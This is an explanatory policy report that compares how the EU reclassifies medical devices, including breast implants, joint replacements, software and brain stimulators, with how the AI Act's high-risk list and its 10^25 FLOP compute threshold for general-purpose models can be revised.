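The FDA keeps a list of device types and gives each one a class, whereas the European Union uses general rules. Its Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 contains 22 rules, which makers apply to their own products. Some depend on how a device enters the body or how long it stays there, and one depends on what decisions software informs. For example, a device that surgeons leave in the body for more than 30 days is normally in Class IIb, whether it is a bone plate or a type of device invented after 2017.

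When the European Union changes one rule, it reclassifies every product that fits the new wording, including products that no official has examined. The FDA would have to propose, discuss and finalize a separate reclassification for each device type.

The EU sorts devices into four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Makers of most Class I devices simply declare that their products meet the requirements. For higher classes, the maker must bring in a notified body, an independent organization that checks the product before sale, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Notified bodies are mostly private companies, and national governments authorize them.

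### Who can ask for a different class

A maker has an incentive to read the rules in favor of a lower class. If its notified body disagrees, the regulator in the maker's home country decides. But a notified body usually doesn't review the classification of a Class I device.

The European Commission can also decide how the rules apply to a product or group of products, or make an exception by moving a group to a different class from the one the rules assign. The European Ombudsman's *Proposal for a solution on the decision of the European Commission*, a ruling on one such move, quotes the conditions. The move must be for reasons of public health and based on "new scientific evidence" or on information from monitoring products after sale. The Commission must act when a member state requests it and may act on its own initiative. Before deciding, it consults a group of national experts and then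 a committee of the member states.

Companies, doctors and patients in the EU have no right to petition for a device to be moved to another class, whereas any "interested person" in the United States can do so for many device types. They have to persuade a national government or the Commission to take up their case. The Commission also can't rewrite the general rules by itself, because that takes a new law passed by both Parliament and the Council.

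### Breast implants and artificial joints

The Commission had a similar power to make exceptions under the older device law of 1993. In *Commission Directive 2003/12/EC* (2003), it moved breast implants from Class IIb to Class III at the request of France and the United Kingdom. Its only stated reason was to secure the "highest possible level of safety" by having notified bodies examine the design file for each implant. In Class IIb, notified bodies could approve a maker's quality system without examining that file. The Commission cited no clinical data. Implants already on sale had to pass a new assessment before March 1, 2004, about 13 months after the Commission adopted the directive.

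The stricter class did not prevent the EU's best-known device scandal. In 2010 French inspectors found that Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its files. Examining the design file could not reveal what the factory actually used. The scandal added to the pressure for the 2017 regulation.

France and the United Kingdom also requested the next reclassification, which moved hip, knee and shoulder replacements from Class IIb to Class III. The British regulator was worried about how hip implants were performing, according to FDAnews' *New EC Rule Addresses Hip, Knee and Shoulder Joint Replacements*. This time the Commission explained its reasons at length, in *Commission Directive 2005/50/EC* (2005). It noted that surgeons were operating on more young people, whose implants would have to last for decades, and that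 makers often had no long-term data when sales began. It had also learned that seemingly minor changes to a trouble-free implant could make it fail early. The FDA had raised much the same worry about new contact lenses in 1983.

These are sensible reasons for examining each design, but the Commission named no study and gave no failure rates, so outsiders could not check how large the problem was. It did draw the boundary with some care, leaving other artificial joints in Class IIb because they carried a lower risk of repeat surgery, and excluding accessories such as screws, plates and instruments.

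The new class applied from September 2007, and makers of joints already on sale had until September 2009 or September 2010 to meet its requirements, depending on how a notified body had first assessed the joints. DePuy recalled its metal-on-metal hips just before the September 2010 deadline.

The Gray Sheet's *Device Type Reclassification Urged As Alternative To EU Implant Proposal* reports that Eucomed, the European device makers' association, had asked governments for this kind of narrow change, in which specific products move instead of all Class IIb implants together. Eucomed was also frustrated with the joints directive when it appeared, according to Clinica's *European industry voices anger over joint reclassification Directive*.

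The 2017 regulation included both exceptions in the general rule on implants. It also added surgical mesh to Class III, including the hernia mesh that the FDA had left in Class II a year earlier.

### Software under Rule 11

Under the 1993 law, most medical software that ran separately from a device was in Class I. Rule 11 of the 2017 regulation puts software in Class IIa if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could seriously worsen someone's health or lead to surgery, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors bodily processes is in Class IIa, or IIb if a change in a vital sign could mean immediate danger. All other software is in Class I.

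Little medical software falls into that last category, since nearly all of it informs a decision of some kind. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that the rule has moved most medical software, including most apps that help patients manage their own conditions, into the higher classes.

Rule 11 was part of a general overhaul of device law, and no particular software failure triggered it. Lawmakers cited no study of injuries from software. They argued that a wrong answer from a program can lead a doctor to do harm, which is true but doesn't show how often it happens. The rule bases a program's class on how severe the harm could be, without considering its probability, so years of safe use can't lower the class.

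At about the same time, the FDA was lowering the risk class of image analyzers, but its decision covered only a few kinds of software, while Rule 11 covered all kinds.

### Brain stimulators and cosmetic lasers

The 2017 regulation also covers some products with no medical purpose, such as lasers for hair removal and headsets that stimulate the brain to improve concentration. The rules for powered devices that treat or diagnose patients refer to a medical purpose, so they could not apply to these products. A catch-all rule put them in Class I instead, even where similar medical equipment was in a higher class.

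In July 2022, Belgium, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain asked the European Commission to close the gap, in letters that the Commission says differed only in the signature. The Commission published a draft two weeks later and adopted the final act on December 1, 18 weeks after the request. By comparison, the FDA took two and a half years to reclassify surgical staplers, counting only from its own proposal.

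*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2347* (2022) moved hair-removal lasers to Class IIa, and lasers for other skin treatment and machines for removing fat to Class IIb. The Commission justified these classes by known side effects, such as burns and lasting changes in skin color, and by the classes of similar medical devices. It moved brain stimulators from the lowest class to the highest, listing risks including seizures and atypical brain development, and added that changes to brain activity might be hard to reverse.

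PlatoScience, a Danish maker of brain stimulators, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. Only five of the governments' sources dealt with brain stimulation. Most dated from 2013 or 2014, although the law requires new evidence. By the company's count, researchers publish more than a thousand peer-reviewed articles on the subject every year. The Commission replied that it was not a scientific body and had to rely on the governments' experts. It had checked that the sources supported the risks in the letters, but had not looked for evidence against those risks.

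The public comments might have filled that gap, but the Commission collected them over four weeks during the summer holidays and didn't publish the list of sources. It received 21 responses. According to PlatoScience, only four concerned brain stimulators, and all four were highly critical. Three objected that the draft put a stimulator for non-medical use in a higher class than the same equipment for medical use.

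That difference is defensible because a patient may accept some risk in exchange for treatment and has a doctor nearby, while someone using a headset at home has neither the treatment nor the doctor. But the Commission attributed the dangers to the technology itself. PlatoScience said that notified bodies and ethics boards had begun to cite those dangers as objections to medical and research uses, which the act did not cover.

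In November 2023 the Ombudsman found that the Commission had not checked the evidence well enough to know whether it justified the reclassification. The European Ombudsman's *Commission agrees to Ombudsman proposal to verify evidence* (2024) reports that the Commission agreed to ask an EU scientific committee for a review. But the Commission defended the consultation, suggesting that a low response from experts who knew about the draft might be "a signal of support".

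Researchers continued the criticism in a journal letter, *Note of concern regarding the sources of scientific evidence* (2025). The scientific committee published its preliminary opinion in December 2025, three years after the reclassification. According to the summary in the European Office of Cyprus' *Public consultation*, the committee found strong evidence that the main techniques are safe under professional supervision, but little information about non-medical use. It was also concerned about people using do-it-yourself devices at home without supervision. These findings give some support for caution about home use, but much less for the broad warnings in the 2022 act. The review would have been more useful before the Commission chose the class.

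### Too few bodies to certify the products

Moving a device to a higher risk class changes how it is checked only if someone is available to check it. The 2017 regulation gave notified bodies far more work, and each first had to requalify under the new rules. By late 2022 only 36 had done so. They had received about 8,100 applications and issued about 2,000 certificates, while more than 21,000 certificates under the old law were due to expire between January 2023 and May 2024.

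Reclassification only partly explains this. Rule 11 and similar changes added products to the queue that had never needed a notified body before, but devices whose class had not changed also needed new certificates, and the regulation required more clinical evidence generally.

The EU responded by moving the deadlines. It first postponed the start of the regulation from May 2020 to May 2021 because of the pandemic. Products with old certificates then had until May 2024 to comply. In late 2022 Parliament's health committee called another delay "inevitable" and wanted its length to depend on risk class, according to Citeline's *European Parliament Calls For Risk-Related Extensions Under MDR And IVDR*. A March 2023 law did this, giving Class III devices and many Class IIb implants until the end of 2027 and most others until the end of 2028.

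The table compares the deadlines for products that were already on sale when the EU moved them to a higher risk class. For brain stimulators, the deadline depends on whether the maker needs a clinical trial.

| Products | Move | Adopted | First deadline | Current or final deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast implants | IIb to III | February 2003 | March 2004 | March 2004 |
| Hips, knees and shoulders | IIb to III | August 2005 | September 2009 or 2010 | September 2009 or 2010 |
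| Most medical software | I to IIa or higher | April 2017 | May 2020 | December 2028 |
| Non-medical brain stimulators | I to III | December 2022 | June 2025 or 2028 | December 2028 or 2029 |

The two narrow reclassifications happened on schedule. But software that was in Class I before the regulation took effect can stay on sale without a notified body's certificate for more than 11 years after lawmakers decided it needed one.

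The extensions kept useful products available, but they favor old designs over new ones. A product loses its extra time if the maker significantly changes its design or purpose, and a new product needs a certificate at once. This is particularly awkward for software, because a maker who wants to fix a weakness may have to choose between making a smaller fix and waiting for a certificate.

### The proposal of December 2025

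In October 2024 Parliament called for a "systematic revision" of the device rules, as Euronews (2024) reported. The Commission's evaluation then found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). On December 16, 2025 the Commission published its *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025).

The proposal would rewrite Rule 11. A Commission official quoted by RAPS said the aim was to match software classes more closely to clinical risk. The law firm A&O Shearman expects that significantly more software could fall into Class I, where makers generally don't need a notified body. All reusable surgical instruments would also go into Class I, whatever part of the body they touch, and accessories to powered implants would move to a lower class. Certificates would generally no longer expire after five years, though notified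 bodies would still carry out periodic reviews. The proposal would also change how the AI Act applies to medical devices.

If the new Rule 11 takes effect before the end of 2028, some programs will have moved to a higher class and back down without ever passing the stricter review. Their makers will have gained by waiting, while competitors who paid for certification early will no longer need it. There also won't be much evidence about whether the stricter class made that software safer, since so much of it stayed under the old rules.

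Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The member states adopted their own position in the Council on December 8, 2026, and the two institutions still have to agree on a final law. TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, warned in *Medizinprodukte* that the Council's version would leave safety gaps by reducing independent checks. It would rather keep the requirements and make checks lighter and cheaper for makers with a proven record. Its members earn money from these checks, so it has a stake in the outcome. But its suggestion would at least make a maker's burden depend on evidence about that maker's products, which a general classification rule can't do.

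## Revising the list of high-risk AI uses in the EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies many AI systems by a list of uses, unlike the EU's device law, which classifies products by general rules. The European Commission can add, change or remove an entry on the list without new legislation, but as of December 2026 it appears never to have done so. Every change to the Act's tiers so far has come from Parliament and the Council, which amended the law in July 2026.

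### Two routes into the high-risk tier

An AI system is high-risk either because Annex III lists its use or because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one. Annex I lists the EU laws on those products in two sections. The high-risk duties apply directly to AI in toys, medical devices and other products covered by Section A. For cars, aircraft and other products covered by Section B, the duties apply only after the EU has written them into the law on that product.

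Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, border control, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, only the particular uses it lists count as high-risk under the annex. For example, the Commission does not consider a camera that detects traffic offenses high-risk, even though it is a law enforcement tool.

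A provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, can claim an exception for a listed use. Article 6 allows this if the system poses no significant risk because it does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment
- does preparatory work for an assessment

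Systems that profile individual people never qualify for exemption from the high-risk tier. Providers of other systems decide for themselves whether their system qualifies, without anyone's prior approval. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment with its official reasons, providers that claim the exemption must document their assessment before sale and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment.

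The Commission can also address doubtful cases through guidelines. These were due by February 2, 2026 (datalawgy, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026). A draft appeared on May 19, and the final version is planned for the end of 2026 (EU AI Regulation Decoded, *Draft high risk guidelines*, 2026). The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, if the guidelines say that an existing entry covers a use, providers may respond much as they would to a new entry.

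### The tests for adding and removing uses

The table shows the Commission's powers over the list and its exceptions. The tests for the list come from *Article 7*, an annotated copy of that article by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. The tests for the exceptions come from Article 6.

| Change | What the Commission must show | Must it act? |
|---|---|---|
| Add or modify a use | The use is in one of the eight areas, and its risk is at least equal to that of uses already listed | No |
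| Remove a use | The use no longer poses any significant risk, and removing it would not lower overall protection | No |
| Add or modify an exception | Concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk; overall protection must not fall | No |
| Delete an exception | Concrete and reliable evidence that protection would otherwise fall | Yes |

Anything else, such as a ninth area, a new banned practice or a change to Annex I, requires legislation.

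Article 7 gives 11 criteria for judging the risk of a use. They include how widely people use the system, how severe the harm could be, whether a person can override the system or opt out of its result, and whether the outcome is reversible. The Commission must also weigh the benefits. It considers both past harm and "significant concerns" about future harm, which documented allegations can support. The FDA was stricter about evidence on electroconvulsive therapy and gave individual patients' accounts no formal weight.

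The Commission must also consider how well existing EU law prevents the harm or gives victims a remedy other than damages. Excluding damages is notable because Rogers's study of American devices found some evidence that lawsuits made them safer.

The tests for adding and removing uses both make the existing list hard to change. Suppose officials scored risk from 0 to 10, treated anything above 3 as significant, and found that listed uses typically scored about 6. They could neither add an unlisted use that scored 5 nor remove a listed use whose score had fallen to 5. The Act has no such scores, and Article 7 does not specify whether a new use must match a typical entry or only the least risky one. Requiring it to match only the least risky entry would make additions much easier. The FDA, by contrast, applies the same basic test whether it is raising or lowering a device's risk class.

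A use can also fail to qualify because it falls outside the eight areas. In the Commission's first review of the list, one member state asked whether self-help therapy chatbots should be high-risk. The Commission answered that some already count as medical devices and that most of the others match no listed use. A chatbot for general emotional support does not seem to fit any of the areas, so listing it might well require legislation.

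The Act will also produce more evidence about listed uses than about unlisted ones, because providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to the authorities and providers of unlisted systems will not. The reports could help the Commission decide whether to remove a use, but they will be little help in deciding what to add. American medical device law avoids this problem by requiring makers of devices in every risk class to report adverse events.

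### Objections and periodic reviews

The Commission changes the list by delegated act, after consulting experts from the member states. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Either can block the act by objecting, but they cannot rewrite it. They can also take away the Commission's power to change the list.

The Commission's power to revise the list lasts for five years from August 1, 2024, and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. It is unclear whether the Commission can use this power yet. The Future of Life Institute marks Article 7 as applying only from December 2, 2027, because the 2026 amendment postponed the whole part of the Act that contains it. But the Commission has written that the Act provides for revision even before the high-risk rules apply. Either way, no high-risk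 duties would apply to a newly listed use until December 2, 2027.

Article 112 of the Act requires the European Commission to assess every year whether to amend the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. By August 2, 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must also consider whether to add new areas to the high-risk list or widen existing ones. A review of the whole Act is due by August 2, 2029.

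These clauses require the Commission to report, but the list stays the same if it reports late or recommends nothing. The first annual review was due in August 2025. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*, reported that the Commission had missed that deadline. The review appeared in May 2026. The deadline that Congress set for daily-wear contact lenses in 1990 was stronger, because the lenses moved to a lower risk tier by default once the deadline had passed.

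Under Article 7, nobody outside the Commission, not even a member state, has a right to start a revision of the list, whereas both EU and US medical device law give some outside parties a similar right over device classifications.

### What it would take to add tenant screening

Some landlords use software to score rental applicants. Annex III lists software that rates a person's creditworthiness, but respondents to a European Commission consultation said the annex does not clearly cover tenant screening. The Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first annual review, marked tenant screening for further monitoring.

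To add tenant screening to the list, the Commission would first have to place it in one of the eight areas. That should be fairly easy, because "essential services" is one of them and the Act's preamble gives housing as an example of such a service.

The Commission would then have to show that the risk is at least as great as that of listed uses, of which credit scoring is the obvious comparison. Several criteria favor listing. An applicant usually can't opt out of the landlord's software, and in a tight housing market the landlord has much more power than the applicant. The outcome is also hard to reverse, because someone else may have the home by the time anyone finds an error.

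For the remaining criteria, the Commission would need data to estimate how many landlords use such software, how often they follow its score and whether it wrongly rejects some groups more than others. It would have to weigh these harms against benefits such as quicker decisions, and explain why EU laws on data protection and discrimination do not already control the risk. Those laws give rejected applicants some rights, but applicants can hardly use them if they don't know about the score.

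If the evidence were good enough, the Commission could consult experts and adopt the delegated act, and the objection period would follow. The hardest part would be collecting evidence from companies that have no duty to report incidents.

### What the first review found

The Commission proposed no change to Annex III in its review. It wrote that an addition needs "a demonstrable and comparable risk", and that novelty or public concern is not enough. Its evidence came from the member states, a public consultation and a database of AI incidents.

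Many member states saw no need to change the list, and seven confirmed this in writing. They thought it was too early to amend the list because the duties attached to it did not yet apply. The consultation received 547 responses in the summer of 2025, and about a fifth suggested adding to the list or extending it. The Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the list. It had interpreted the low response on brain stimulators similarly.

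The incident database of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, contained 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. The European Commission judged that almost half fell outside the Act or that other EU laws covered them well enough. It examined about 30% more closely, and a third of those, roughly 380 incidents, concerned the areas in Annex III. Many matched uses already on the list, but a "considerable number" did not clearly match any. A significant number of incidents involved political disinformation, mostly faked videos and images.

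The Commission warned that the database is incomplete and draws mostly on news coverage, so it captures some harms much better than others. News outlets report a faked video of a politician, but they usually don't cover a family that loses its home because of a bad score. The Commission also declined to list AI used for independent study as high-risk, partly because it had found no incidents. That is a fair reason not to add the use yet, but it is weak evidence of safety, since news outlets rarely report that a pupil learned less from a poor program.

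Besides tenant screening, the Commission is monitoring software for debt collection, for insurance other than life and health, and for deciding who can get a phone or utility contract, as well as AI companions. Its next review is due in 2026.

### The 2026 amendment

Lawmakers changed far more than the Commission did. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and it took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the high-risk duties for listed uses were due to start. It delayed those duties by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to August 2, 2028. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the enacted text, shows that lawmakers left the list in Annex III as it was.

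A system that reaches the market before its duties start can also remain exempt long afterward, because the Act will apply to it only if the provider significantly changes its design. Units sold later are exempt too if the provider lawfully sold at least one unit of the same model before the deadline. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final compliance date, August 2, 2030. The delay therefore gives companies 16 more months to bring listed systems to market under the old rules. Like the extensions for medical devices, the exemption discourages significant redesigns, including ones that would fix a weakness.

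The amendment also requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by August 2, 2027, limiting some of the high-risk duties for regulated products in Section A. It can do so only where the law on that product gives equal or better protection. The power to add high-risk uses has no such deadline. In principle, the reductions should leave people as safe as before, but that depends on how carefully the Commission compares the two sets of rules.

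The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so the Act's high-risk duties no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2, 2028. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) objects that this leaves worker safeguards unsettled for two years. It describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognize a person, with no record to show why. The concern is reasonable, although the Act's own duties would not have covered machinery before August 2027 even without the amendment.

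Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The change can take a product's software out of the high-risk tier without any new evidence about that product.

### The ban on nudification apps

One change in the amendment clearly moved some AI uses to a higher risk tier. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Apps that digitally undress people in photographs are the best-known examples.

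The existing bans did not cover these tools. Two of them concern AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in harmful ways, but the Commission concluded that neither applied because the apps do not manipulate their victims into doing anything. Little else in the Act applied beyond its rules on labeling deepfakes. Lawmakers banned the tools without first classifying them as high-risk.

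Under the ban, a company may not sell an app whose purpose is to make such images, but a general image generator is legal if it has reasonable and adequate safeguards, such as filters that reliably block these requests. For general generators, the ban works much like an FDA special control, since the product can stay on the market if its maker manages the risk. Businesses and public bodies may not use any AI system to produce the material. The Act does not cover private individuals acting for personal reasons, though criminal law may.

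Lawmakers and governments were already pushing for a ban when Bertuzzi wrote about the late review in March 2026, so the annual review did not start this change. The review recorded the gap in May, while the amendment was still under negotiation. The ban also had two advantages that tenant screening lacked. The harm was unusually easy to demonstrate, because the victims were identifiable and the images were themselves evidence, and a bill to amend the Act was already before Parliament.

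### Was the delay justified?

The official reasons for the delay were that the technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were not ready on time. The European Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the 2026 date risked a significant rise in costs. This is a good argument for a later start, because a company that had to test its software before the standards existed might have paid for the wrong tests, and in some countries it would have had no authority to consult.

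The Commission's original proposal followed that reasoning more closely. The duties for listed uses would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2, 2027. Lawmakers chose the fixed date instead. Companies can plan around it, but the duties will start then whether the standards arrive early or are late again, unless lawmakers grant another delay.

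Critics disagree about what a real revision would have contained. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act regulates too much and asks too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and only gave the EU more time. Ståhl and Romani, by contrast, fear that the EU has already weakened protection. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, found the same division over the EU's wider deregulation drive, which industry calls too slow and digital-rights groups say goes too far.

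Raposo is right that the delay did not settle which uses belong in the tier. Missing standards make it hard to comply with the duties, but they don't prevent anyone from studying whether tenant screening is as risky as credit scoring. The delay also postpones some of the evidence needed to decide this. Under the original date, the 2027 review could have drawn on about a year of experience with the duties for listed uses. Now there will be none, and when the Commission reports on the eight areas in August 2028, those duties will have applied for only eight months.

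## Revising compute thresholds for AI models

Lawmakers agreed in December 2023 on 10^25 FLOP as the AI Act's compute threshold for the stricter tier of general-purpose models. If earlier trends have held, the largest training runs now use about a hundred times as much compute as they did then. That growth is a reason to raise the threshold, but developers also now need much less compute to reach the same ability, which favors lowering it.

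### Why the law counts arithmetic

Tests can't classify a model before it exists, and users discover some abilities only after release. Training compute is available earlier, because a developer can estimate it from two design choices:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it is trained on. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the EU's threshold.

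Outsiders can check the training compute figure fairly easily. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reached and the time they ran. The two methods usually give results within a factor of two of each other. A regulator could also compare the result with a cloud company's records, without seeing the model's design.

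Larger training runs have consistently produced models that predict text better, and those models tend to do better across many tests. The link between training compute and performance is much weaker for any single task. Training compute is therefore a rough guide to how capable a model is overall, but poor evidence of whether it can help someone make a pathogen.

Models that take more compute to train also tend to cost more. Epoch AI, a research organization that follows trends in AI, estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and Anthropic's chief executive said it cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. A high compute threshold therefore exempts most small developers.

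*Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, describes 10^25 FLOP as an "initial threshold" that should change over time and calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" of capability. The compute total includes fine-tuning and generating artificial training data as well as the main training run. It leaves out the compute a finished model uses to answer questions, although many recent models do much better when they can reason for longer.

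Compute thresholds also leave a gap when one company improves a model that another company made. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the second company becomes responsible as a provider only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training did. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on later training that strengthened the model's reasoning, or about a quarter of what the earlier stage took. A different company could therefore have done that later training without becoming the provider.

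### How a model enters and leaves the tier

A model belongs in the Act's stricter tier if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and passing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that they do. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will pass it. The European Commission (2025) tells developers to estimate their compute before the main training run begins, so the notification may arrive before there is a model to test.

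A developer can try to rebut the presumption in the same notification. It has the burden of proving that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, for instance because it is less capable than the most advanced models. It should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the developer. If not, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a developer that doesn't comply while waiting for an answer risks being in breach.

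If a compute threshold is outdated, developers could use rebuttals to seek exceptions for individual models. A developer whose new model is as capable as the original GPT-4 can argue that it is far from the most advanced. But the Commission has to examine each argument, and a procedure for exceptions works badly if most models above the threshold could qualify.

The Commission can also designate a model that is below 10^25 FLOP. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, a law firm's copy of that annex, lists seven criteria:

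- number of parameters
- size or quality of the training data
- training compute, or a substitute such as cost or energy use
- types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- test results, autonomy and access to tools
- reach in the EU market
- number of registered end users

Only the criterion on reach includes a figure. The European Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, so a popular model of modest ability could meet that criterion. For AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, the Commission has written that autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive.

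Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, the developer of a designated model can request a reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal. The request must contain reasons that have arisen since the decision. This is stricter than the FDA's concept of new information, which can include a new analysis of old data. Article 52 provides no equivalent right for models that entered the tier through the compute presumption and later fell behind newer models, as nearly all will.

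### Two reasons to move the line in opposite directions

Suppose that the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of e each year. After t years, a model trained with C FLOP has the capability that once took

C × e^t

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That makes e, the factor by which compute efficiency grows each year, about 2.83, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Their data end in 2023, and progress may have been faster since then.

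Under the central estimate, three years of progress make each unit of compute about 23 times as effective. A model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 should therefore be about as capable as one trained with 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP in December 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced that month, took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A model can now have several times the effective compute of Gemini 1.0 Ultra and stay below the threshold.

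To keep covering models with the same capability, the Commission would have to lower the threshold to about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is only about 4.4 times the level at which its guidelines begin to treat a model as general-purpose, 10^23 FLOP. In May 2025, Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 models that were probably above that level.

The growth of the largest training runs is a reason to raise the threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts that growth at 4.6 times a year, or about 97 times in three years. Training Gemini 1.0 Ultra took about five times the threshold. If the trend has held, the largest run now takes about 500 times the threshold, and the Commission would need to raise the threshold almost a hundredfold to bring the ratio back to five.

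| What the line should hold constant | Line needed in December 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Capability, if e = 1.8 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Capability, if e = 2.83 | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| Capability, if e = 5.3 | 6.7 × 10^22 |
| Ratio to the largest training runs | 9.7 × 10^26 |

The central estimate for capability and the figure for the largest runs differ by a factor of about 2,200, so no single threshold can track both. A threshold fixed at 10^25 FLOP tracks neither well, because each year it covers more models that are far behind the leaders, while increasingly capable models can fall below it.

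The estimates of e are the weakest part of this calculation. They measure how well models predict text, while the compute needed for dangerous abilities could fall at a different rate. Erben and colleagues point out that experiments to measure efficiency on the largest models would be prohibitively expensive.

### How many models are above the line

Epoch AI counts 33 publicly known models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that it believes are below that level, though it can't be sure. The list ends with models from mid-2025, so the total must now be higher.

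Developers seldom publish their training compute, and Epoch labels ten of its 33 estimates speculative. It inferred some others from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Errors of that size matter for models near the threshold. For example, the developer of Inflection-2.5 reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, or 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch still counted the model as above the threshold because it outperforms an older model from the same company that took 10^25 FLOP.

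Forecasts of how many models will exceed compute thresholds vary widely. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues' projections for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007 models.

The Commission's evaluation unit has only 36 people to examine these models, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. With 306 models, each person would have more than eight to follow. Developers do much of the testing themselves, but Commission staff still have to read the results.

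Some of that work will concern older models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 into compliance. Any model from 2023 that is still on sale will be about four years old by then and unlikely to be among the most advanced.

### Raising the line, reviewing it or tying it to the leaders

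Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They want it to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that a regulator with limited staff can examine each one thoroughly. Epoch gives numerical estimates for 25 of the 33 models on its list, and only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 exceed 10^26. The other 23, including GPT-4 and two models from the French company Mistral, would no longer face the presumption.

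Raising the threshold tenfold would help only briefly, because training compute growing 4.6 times a year would offset the increase in about 18 months. Epoch's median forecast is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 and 80 in its more extreme scenarios. The new threshold would probably soon cover more than the study's intended 10 to 20 models.

The study therefore also proposes reviewing the threshold twice a year. Reviewers would count the models above it, look at what recent models can do and estimate how quickly efficiency is improving. They would also publish the range in which future thresholds are likely to fall, so that developers don't find the rules changed halfway through a training run, which can take two to six months. In its detailed discussion, the study leans toward continuous assessment by a permanent body of experts, with a procedure for emergencies.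 Erben and colleagues admit that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier, which is a good argument for frequent reviews.

The third option is a relative threshold, such as one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. It would rise automatically, and the number of models above it should stay fairly stable. It also fits the Act's definition, which compares each model with the most advanced ones. If new dangers tend to appear first in the largest models, a small team should spend its time on those models.

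#### What a relative line would miss

A relative threshold ignores how capable the models below it have become, and a model that can help someone build a weapon is still dangerous after a competitor trains a better one. If the Commission had tied the threshold to the largest training runs in December 2023, it would now be about 9.7 × 10^26 FLOP. After three years of better methods, a model just below that threshold would be as capable as one trained with 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2023, or about 440 times the compute of Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

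According to the study, an ability that was alarming at first may become less so as society adapts, because defenders can use AI to find and repair the weaknesses that attackers exploit. This is plausible for some risks, such as cyberattacks. But a formula tied to the largest training runs would assume that defenses improve as fast as those runs grow, which may not be true.

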